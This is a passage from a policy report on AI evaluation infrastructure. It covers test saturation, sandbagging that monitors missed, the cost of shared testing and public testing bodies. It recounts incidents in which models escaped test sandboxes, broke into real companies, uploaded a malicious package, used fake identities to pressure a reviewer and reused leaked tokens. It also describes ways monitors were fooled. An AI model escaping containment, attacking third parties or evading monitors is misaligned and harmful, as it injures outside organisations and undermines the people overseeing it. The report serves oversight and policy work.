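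The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for perfect realism. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had expressed awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness it expressed does not fully explain its better result.

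The same system card describes many errors in automated tests:

- A public grader for a cyber benchmark could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended vulnerability, so OpenAI added an AI agent to check.
- In a protein test, some early versions of the model worked out that exactly one of five answers was right, because the name of a setting contained the words "single_true".
- An older test of research skills included problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.
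- In a test of whether a monitor notices actions taken without consent, most of the monitor's apparent misses came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, not from hidden reasoning.

OpenAI found the last of these by reading transcripts manually. Its experts also found that Astra's first successful browser attack was against a build that lacked some of the official version's protections. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find possible cheating, but several people check the flagged runs. AISI had language models grade laboratory protocols, then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory. Automation therefore moves people from running tests to checking them, and longer tasks produce longer transcripts to check.

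Automated graders can also miss deliberate deception. OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the sandbagging on the dangerous knowledge questions, even when nobody had told the model to hide it. A tester can run such a monitor on millions of transcripts, but that doesn't help if the monitor makes the same mistake in all of them.

### Testers don't always need to find the limit

Saturation matters less when a tester only wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Coefficient Giving distinguishes between tests that rule a risk out and tests that rule it in. If a model fails at a step that every route to the harm requires, the tester can rule the risk out without measuring what else the model can do. To rule the risk in, the tester needs tasks so realistic and difficult that success would be compelling evidence that the model can cause serious harm. Coefficient Giving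 thinks such tasks will probably take leading experts days or more.

A developer can also avoid the more expensive kind of test by treating a model as if it has the dangerous capability. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four biology tests for High, and OpenAI applies the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't need to know how far above High the model is, so a nearly saturated test is enough to decide whether to apply them. The same test could still show that a smaller model is below High.

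Assuming the worst stops working at the next threshold, because the developer will eventually have to withhold a model that may be harmless. To avoid that, it needs a harder test that can rule out the danger. Such a test works only if the model does its best, so sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is a bigger threat to it than to a test meant to show that a danger exists.

Refusals cause a similar problem. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. This is the cautious way to rule out a danger, but it means that whether Astra exceeded the threshold depended on 16 questions it didn't fully answer. For its Critical tests, OpenAI also uses a version of the model trained not to refuse, which largely avoids the problem.

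### Which pressures come from working separately?

Most of these pressures would affect any tester, including a central one.

| Pressure | What any tester would face | What separate work adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks run out | Models outgrow tasks or learn them in training | Developers build private suites that only they can use |
| Human baselines | Longer tasks take more paid hours | Developers may pay for similar baselines several times |
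| Computing costs | The newest models and hardest tasks cost the most | Little, because every model needs its own runs |
| Fast releases | A full evaluation takes weeks | Competing launch dates shorten the time for outside tests |
| Awareness and cheating | Behaviour in a test may not match behaviour elsewhere | Outside testers may not see the model's reasoning |

Developers duplicate tasks and baselines mainly because they work separately, and they could share these without giving up their own tests. But a shared suite would need a steady supply of new tasks hidden from developers, because every developer would have a reason to train for it and one leak would make its results unreliable for all of them.

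A central tester might find it harder to keep up with releases than developers do, because each developer tests only its own models. If five developers each released a new model every two months, the central tester would have to evaluate 30 models a year. At METR's rate of one to two weeks per model, measuring time horizons alone would take one team 30 to 60 weeks.

The third premise is therefore right that testing is falling behind in some areas, but it puts too much of the blame on separation.

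## What have accidents during testing shown about where and when to test?

In 2026, AI models broke into or interfered with real computer systems during tests run by OpenAI, UK AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. These accidents are evidence about how well different kinds of testers can contain a dangerous model, and about whether testing just before release is too late.

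### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards because it expected a sandbox to contain them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models got out through a software vulnerability, which was previously unknown, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

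The models then took test solutions from a production database, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also cut most of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

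In September a model in training escaped again and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, resumed on 1 October, and now trains them with no internet access. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system three weeks later.

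### One contractor, four developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, and models from all four reached real systems during its tests. Anthropic refers only to an "evaluation partner", but Irregular has said that Meta's incident had the same cause as the ones Anthropic disclosed. The table combines accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) with reporting by Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

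| Developer | Models | Reported harm | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early Opus 4.6, an internal research model | Four incidents: break-ins, user data copied and records deleted, a malicious package installed on 15 systems | 30 July; the fourth incident by mid-September |
| OpenAI | Not named | Break-in at one website; no effect found beyond the site's own data | 4 August |
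| Meta | Muse Spark | Break-in at one company; reportedly changed its internal system | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini | Break-ins at three companies; the model stopped when it realised they were real | 18 September, after a press report |

Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. In one scenario, the name of a fictional company also matched a real domain, which Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes to human error. The matching name explains why several models attacked the same real site, but the open connection alone allowed Mythos 5 to upload a malicious package to a public software repository.

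The connection may not have been simply a technical slip. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular says it will now document each test's set-up with its customers to prevent misunderstandings.

The break-ins also went unnoticed for months. Google's happened in May, and Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Anthropic's earliest was in January, and the company found it in August. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says that ordinary security software is little help, because everything in a hacking exercise looks suspicious.

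Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents that involved six runs. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, so Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests for several weeks. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic now requires outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default, check the environment beforehand and watch the whole test. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber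 incidents* adds that testers must check whether the task is possible.

OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and monitoring, and Meta promised a full account. Google said it had not needed to announce its case because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). But the model stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems, and the open connection was a fault that other developers needed to know about.

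### UK AISI left the connection open on purpose

UK AISI's accident happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, in a test that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not told them how they could use it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

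In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. This was much faster than in Irregular's case, where months passed, but the agents had still been active for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring because the test itself had no monitoring.

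In August the institute set out three changes:

- It would add fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, as its other tests already had, and grant internet access only where staff could justify it.
- It would monitor tests live, with the ability to block an action outside the permitted scope.
- It would design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

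On 1 October AISI published an update on its recent security changes and remaining work. It had already simulated the internet in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which avoided the danger to real projects.

### How far did the causes differ?

OpenAI tried to isolate its models, but they broke out. Irregular's models were supposed to be isolated but weren't, and UK AISI chose not to isolate its models. Better checks before each run would probably have prevented Irregular's accidents, and a stricter policy would have prevented UK AISI's. Neither would necessarily have stopped OpenAI's models, because nobody can check for a vulnerability they don't know about, but a second barrier or a live monitor might have.

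All three testers relied to some extent on the model to stay within the exercise. Anthropic's later analysis shows why this is risky. In July, Anthropic had said its models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

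Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's reconstructions, but they still need a barrier. In an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Testers can block such actions without restoring the safeguards that would spoil a capability test. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier that Anthropic built to look for attempts to leave the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The model can still attack the simulated target with its full capabilities.

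Irregular and UK AISI both argue that a test isolated from the internet may underestimate what a model can do, because real attackers use the internet. Allowing access to a short list of approved sites would preserve some of the realism, but OpenAI's experience with its logging and authentication services suggests that even a few limited connections are hard to secure.

### Do the accidents favour central facilities?

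The accidents are a reason to adopt common rules for isolating test environments. Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how the tests should run. Anthropic has since written its own requirements, and OpenAI is reviewing its procedures separately. A contractor with four customers could therefore end up with four sets of rules. If all four customers required the same checks, the contractor could build one environment that met the requirements, and an outsider could inspect it.

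There is also a case for pooling specialist staff. Few small testers could afford the vast amount of computing power that OpenAI spent on attacking its own training environments. Irregular's repairs protected all four developers at once.

The case for a common site is weaker, because Irregular was already close to being one and its fault affected all four developers. Suppose four developers each run their own site, and each site has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The chance of at least one fault is about 19%, but faults at all four are extremely unlikely. If the developers share one site with the same 5% chance, a fault is less likely but affects all of them. The expected number of affected developers is 0.2 in both cases, so sharing reduces it only if the shared site is safer than the separate ones.

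UK AISI's accident shows that public ownership and expertise don't guarantee safe testing. The institute had published its own sandboxing tools a year earlier, and in early July it described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Neither would have helped much, because the institute had intentionally allowed internet access. It had accepted that risk with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough.

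Testing several developers' models together also created a problem that a single developer's test wouldn't have. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public during UK AISI's test. One agent posted messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. A shared facility would therefore have to isolate the models from one another as well as from the internet.

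The accidents can't show which kind of tester is safest, because nobody has published how many comparable tests each one ran. UK AISI had problems in 8% of its runs and Irregular in fewer than 0.01% of its advanced simulations, but Irregular doesn't state how many of those simulations had an open connection. The public list of accidents may also be incomplete, since Google said nothing until September.

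### METR's argument for testing earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing just before release suits products whose main danger is to the customer. A carmaker can crash-test a car before selling it because an unsold car does little harm. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, for three reasons:

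- Someone could steal it. This risk begins once the company has trained the model, even if nobody uses it.
- Employees could misuse it in secret.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, during internal use or even during training.

METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and monitor that use. It also wanted stronger security, more disclosure about unreleased models and better protection for whistleblowers. It still thought testing before release would probably be necessary.

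The 2026 accidents strongly support METR's argument that models can act harmfully before release. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests it runs before releasing a model, and OpenAI's September escape happened during training. However, the mechanism was more mundane than those in METR's examples. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing any goal beyond solving the exercise they had been given.

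There is less evidence about theft. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The incident involved unauthorised use rather than theft of the weights, but it shows that every outside organisation with access is another way in. None of the accidents involved an employee misusing a model, so they neither support nor weaken that part of the argument.

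Running the same tests earlier would not have been enough. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic reviewed the earlier Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use by staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before deployment remain necessary but control should depend mainly on staged release and live monitoring.

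Earlier testing also means more tests of models that nobody understands well yet, and each test needs a secure environment. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said after the Hugging Face attack that a smart misaligned model would do harm "during training or internal evals already". This supports testing earlier, but also strengthening the sandbox first.

### What a tester who arrives before launch will miss

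An outside body that receives a nearly finished model two weeks before launch can still help prevent misuse by customers, such as cybercrime. It can't undo a theft or a break-in that has already happened, and it probably won't hear about one unless the company reports it. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that such a body might never have received. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity for unauthorised actions, and has informed more than 100 organisations about such actions.

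To learn about such events, an outside body needs access to records and staff as well as to the model. Anthropic has agreed to give METR such access to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

No outside team could read 481 million transcripts, so it would spend much of its time checking whether the company's own monitors catch what they should. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. An outsider could run the same check on any developer's monitor with transcripts of known incidents, such as the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has published. These checks would have to continue after a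 model's launch, since the company will already be training and using the next one.

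## What would a shared testing infrastructure need, and what would it cost?

The fourth premise of the case against lab-by-lab testing is that shared infrastructure would do better. That depends on which parts the developers share and what sharing them costs. Most of the parts already exist in some form, but they are small and belong to different organisations. In Britain and the United States, the biggest gaps are a legal right to test a new model and a computer secure enough to hold one.

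### Access to the model and a safe place to run it

A right of access would require a developer to provide a new model early enough, and in a suitable version, for a tester to examine it properly. Public testers in both countries now rely on voluntary agreements, which can give them a lot of access. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But a developer can end a voluntary agreement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that the technology for confidential audits has matured, and that policymakers can focus on strengthening researchers' legal position.

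The tester also needs somewhere to run the model. Many tests can run on the developer's own servers, but some require the model's weights, and some use very sensitive material, such as information about nuclear weapons design. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* therefore proposes an enlarged government testing centre, CAISI+, with its own computers. It cites other researchers' estimate that 128 to 512 of the best GPUs (the chips that run AI models) would be enough. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, but a tester only has to run the finished model.

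Protecting such a cluster would be harder than buying it. The memo calls for Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND for computers that can withstand attacks by hostile states. The most sensitive part of the cluster would have no connection to outside networks, so it couldn't run tests that need the real internet. According to the consultancy Gladstone AI, which the memo cites, no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough, so the government would have to pay for new research as well as construction. The memo concludes that CAISI+ would need such a cluster to hold a model's weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. Less sensitive tests could run on Energy Department computers.

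### How to run a secret test on a secret model

If a tester sends its questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives them and could train on them, even by accident. If the developer sends the tester the model's weights instead, someone could steal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and finds that existing and proposed methods rarely address the tester's secrets.

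OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with data its users can't see, has a method that protects both sides. It uses a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer or the tester rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company. The chip creates a temporary encryption key, so the cloud company can't read what is in memory. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special rights.
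2. The enclave produces a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the software it is running, and signs it with a key derived from secrets built into the chip. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the tester uploads the questions and the scoring code. Either can supply a dummy version first, so that the other can write compatible code.
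4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may contain blacked-out passages, but the software confirms that these use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed. They then shut the enclave down.

To read the secrets, the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together, or an attacker would have to find a flaw in the software or extract the chip's key.

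OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial of this approach with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used nothing confidential. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test used five rows of a public biology dataset.

Google DeepMind announced the first use with real secrets in August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, taken from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,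 frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and neither tester saw the weights.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model's code entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the enclave's report. Google was therefore the model's developer, the cloud provider and part of the verification process, and the testers had to trust it more than the method should require. A trial on another company's cloud with an independent verifier would be more convincing.

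The model also ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would need at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need whole clusters of enclaves and leave this to future work. Agent tests would be even harder, because the enclave would also have to contain the model's tools and the simulated machines it attacks.

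Keeping a test secret from developers makes some of its errors harder to find. OpenAI discovered several faults in its automated tests by reading transcripts, which a developer can't do if it sees neither the questions nor the answers. A tester could show the developer each set of questions after retiring it, but by then the developer may have had to act on a faulty result.

The US government is still at the research stage. In March 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* that CAISI would use OpenMined's software to study confidential testing. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, and the examples it gives concern AI's effects on workers and productivity, not weapons or hacking.

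### What the developers could test with

A common harness lets different testers run the same task in the same way. UK AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024. Inspect divides a test into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model works on them (for example, which prompts and tools it gets), and a scorer. It can run the same test on models from different developers, confine the model's commands to a sandbox and log every step. METR switched from its own software to Inspect for the version of its time horizon tests published in January 2026.

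Because the solver is separate from the tasks, testers can adapt it to each model while keeping the tasks and scoring the same, as the international network advises. Two testers using Inspect can therefore get different scores if their solvers differ.

The tasks have to stay secret from developers, or their models may learn them. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. One new held-out suite is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, built it with CAISI, which the government had recently renamed CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models get about 67% right, so the suite can still measure progress.

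DualChem appeared about 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership, though the partners may not have spent all that time building the test. Models saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4 in 14 months, so a shared suite that took 20 months to build could be out of date soon after it was ready. Scale has also already run DualChem on about 30 frontier models, and any run through a developer's ordinary interface sends that developer the questions.

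MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme that NIST started in July 2026. Specialists submit datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models without giving developers the data or letting anyone train on it. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the first models process images as well as text. The same arrangement could work for testing dangerous capabilities, but NIST would then need far stronger protection for both the models and the tasks.

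The testing body could replace tasks that become too easy for models by keeping a reserve of unused ones, as MLCommons does with prompts. It could use one batch in each round, then retire it and have the next ready.

Human baselines are probably the easiest part to share, because they contain no company's secrets. If six developers each paid for the $2.88 million set of baselines in the earlier example, they would spend $17.3 million in total on much the same information. But a baseline applies only to the tasks people did and the conditions they worked under, so the developers would have to share the tasks too.

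A minimum standard for elicitation would set how hard a tester must try before concluding that a model lacks an ability. It could specify the number of attempts, the token limit and the tools, and require testing a version of the model without safeguards. Developers have no common minimum now, and the number of attempts they use on Cybench ranges from one to 30. The standard would need frequent revision, because a rule that requires the wrong settings can hide what a model can do. For example, testers required to use ARC-AGI-3's official harness would have missed most of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on the benchmark's public games.

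### Reports, a register and cleared staff

Several formats for reporting tests already exist, including STREAM and *Audit Cards* (2025), which covers context that a score leaves out, such as the auditors' background, the goal of the test and who reviewed the findings. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a NIST consortium has a task group working on standard templates for tests, models and datasets. A common format would cost little compared with the other components, but developers would still have to agree on one and fill it in honestly.

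A register would collect test results and incidents and get them quickly to the people who need them. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security when testing reveals capabilities that could be used for harm. The bureau would pass the reports on to give defenders time to prepare before the information became public. If such a register had existed and also covered accidents during testing, other developers could have learned of Google's break-ins before the press reported them in September.

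Companies will report less if outsiders can obtain their secrets from the government. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the CAISI+ plan by the think tank IAPS, therefore proposes exempting sensitive commercial information from freedom-of-information law. The exemption would also make it harder for the public to check the testers' work.

Some tests require staff with security clearances, because the details of how someone might build a weapon are secret. CAISI already borrows experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to IAPS, the Commerce Department can't originate work at the highest levels of classification, so CAISI+ would also need facilities and computers from the Energy or Defense Department.

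Salaries are another obstacle. The CAISI+ plan calls for recruiting 80 to 150 technical staff through special hiring rules and competitive pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a research centre that the government would fund but not run directly, giving it some of the flexibility of a private organisation.

### What sharing would save

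A simple model separates the costs that sharing reduces from those it doesn't. Suppose *N* developers each spend *F* a year on building a task suite, including its human baselines. Each then tests *R* models at a cost of *v* per model. If they work separately, they pay a total of

*N*(*F* + *Rv*).

If they share one suite, they build it once but still have to run it on every model. They also pay *C* for coordination, which includes agreeing on the tasks, keeping them secret and negotiating contracts. The total is

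*F* + *NRv* + *C*,

and the saving is (*N* − 1)*F* − *C*. The running cost, *v*, has disappeared from the saving because it is the same in both cases.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume six developers that test four models each, and a suite that costs $10 million.

| | Each run costs $1 million | Each run costs $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate suites | $84 million | $300 million |
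| Shared suite | $34 million + *C* | $250 million + *C* |
| Saving | $50 million − *C* | $50 million − *C* |
| Saving if coordination is free | 60% | 17% |

Sharing therefore reduces the cost of building tests but not the cost of running them. If running tests on the newest models keeps getting more expensive, the savings will become a smaller share of the total cost, even if the dollar amount saved stays the same.

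The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu, provides a rough check on the cost of a run. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres test models for the US government, and estimates that this would cost $20 million to $50 million a year after the first year, for about 15 to 30 evaluations. That is $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation, including staff time for secure equipment and reports. The lower figure in the table is therefore plausible, but Liu calls the estimate a starting point, and a full set of tests could cost more because her centres would concentrate on cyber capabilities.

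The model also holds only if one suite can replace all six, and developers have good reasons to keep some of their own tests. If only a share *s* of each suite overlaps with the others, the saving falls to *s*(*N* − 1)*F* − *C*. With an overlap of 40%, the saving would be $20 million minus the cost of coordination.

Frequent renewal, by contrast, strengthens the case for a shared suite. If models improve so fast that each suite lasts only six months, every developer has to build two a year. At $1 million per run, the separate total rises to $144 million and the shared total to $44 million plus *C*, so the possible saving doubles to $100 million.

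Sharing results can also reduce the number of runs. In the example, each outside body that repeats all 24 evaluations at $1 million each adds $24 million to the bill. When the US institute authorised Scale AI to assess models on its behalf, the plan was that companies could test once and, if they chose, share the results with institutes around the world, according to FedScoop. The drawback is that nobody then repeats the test, so faults are harder to find. The American, British and Singaporean institutes found the faults in their maths scores only because all three had run the same test.

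Coordination is the hardest cost to estimate. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing for an enclave below 5%, and say that legal agreements and code reviews are now the main obstacle. Koivula and Tlaie mention that competitors who pool resources can also raise antitrust concerns. They think an independently run fund would help.

But the model leaves out the coordination costs of separate testing. If six developers each negotiate access with ten testers, they need 60 agreements, compared with 16 if all the developers and testers sign with one central body. Sharing could even reduce coordination costs if one standard contract replaced most of the individual ones.

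The saving also depends on developers giving up test suites they would otherwise build. They may keep those suites even when a government body starts testing, because they still need results during training and may not be allowed to see the government's tasks. The new body would then add to the total cost. The CAISI+ plan would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, while the six developers could save at most $50 million. The comparison is rough, because CAISI+ would also do research and advise the president in emergencies. Still, the plan probably wouldn't save money, so its supporters need to argue that independent tests and secret government knowledge are worth paying for.

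### What the main proposals cover

The earliest of these proposals, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), concentrates on coordination. It proposes a single organisation of developers and outside testers that would coordinate tests and produce standards, so that testers do not concentrate on a few extreme risks and neglect others. It also discusses which evaluations should come first, who should carry them out and how to accredit testers, but leaves fundraising to a later, final proposal. The consortium would mainly provide common methods, reporting and a way to pass on results. Including the developers it was meant to scrutinise would make access easier to arrange, but the consortium would then find it harder to defend its independence.

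The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a neutral go-between that would accredit auditors, fund them, and assign them to audits. This would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, which none of the shared tools above would do. The auditors would still need access to a model and a safe place to test it.

Scale AI proposes that the government name the risks it cares about and that outside companies build and run the tests under voluntary access agreements. This would require no new law or agency. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the idea because it would be an obvious candidate for that work.

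The remaining plans would have the US government or its research centres do the testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, would set up a compulsory programme in the Energy Department. Liu's memo would add independent assessors to the voluntary process that President Trump's executive order created in June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a secret cyber benchmark and decides which models meet it. Liu wants research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to carry out the tests, though the NSA would still make the final decision.

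| Component | CAISI+ | Senate bill | Liu's memo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Voluntary, with a study of new legal powers | Compulsory, including weights on request | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| Secure computers | Isolated cluster, plus Energy Department computers | No facility specified | Existing secure centres, plus new equipment |
| Secret tests | National-security tests | Classified tests, with "blind" ones where feasible | Classified cyber benchmarks |
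| Minimum effort | None set | Must match or exceed expected real-world jailbreaks | None set |
| Reports | Warnings to the president; yearly reports to Congress | Report to each developer; yearly plan for Congress | Classified report with methods, results and limitations |
| Incident register | To be studied | Data on the likelihood of incidents | None |
| Staff | 80–150 technical staff | No number given | 38–58 staff-years a year |
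| Cost | $155–275 million for setup, then $67–155 million a year | No budget given | $30–75 million in the first year, then $20–50 million a year |

None of the three plans covers human baselines, a harness that developers could also use, or how often the government should replace its tests, which are the components that would do most to reduce duplicated work. The plans are better suited to helping the government assess a model independently than to giving the industry shared tests.

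The Senate bill has the strongest right of access. A developer would have to provide code, training data, weights and other details on request, and could not release its model unless it complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The bill requires only that the developer take part, so a company could still release a model that did badly in testing. It applies only to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Energy Department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently might stay outside the law for some time.

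The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have provided much more, $2.4 billion a year for five years. That money would also have paid for developing AI models, datasets and computing infrastructure, so the total isn't an estimate of testing costs. The bill is now defunct, according to the legislation database AGORA.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the CAISI+ plan could complement each other, because the bill would give the government the power to demand a model and the plan includes a budget and a design for a secure facility to hold it. But the Energy Department would have to start its programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, while CAISI+ would begin building its most secure facility only after 12 to 18 months. The department already runs classified laboratories, but if the Federation of American Scientists is right that no existing data centre is secure enough for frontier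 models, the government could have the right to demand weights well before it could store them safely.

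## Which shared testing bodies exist, and what have they achieved?

Several public bodies examine models from more than one developer, but none has everything a full shared infrastructure would need. Britain has the best-funded team of testers, and the European Union has the strongest legal powers. The United States has a small testing centre. Since the summer of 2026, it has also had a secret review in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the government should examine before release.

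| Body | Main task | How it gets models | Power over releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Tests models and reports to developers and the British government | Voluntary agreements | None |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Tests models for risks to national security | Voluntary agreements with five developers | None |
| NSA-led review | Measures hacking ability with a classified test | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | None under the executive order |
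| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules for general-purpose models | Can demand information and run its own evaluations | Can restrict access and impose fines |
| International network of institutes | Compares testing methods | Mostly uses models that anyone can download | None |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023, the year of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests the leading developers' models and sends the developers its findings, but it doesn't approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

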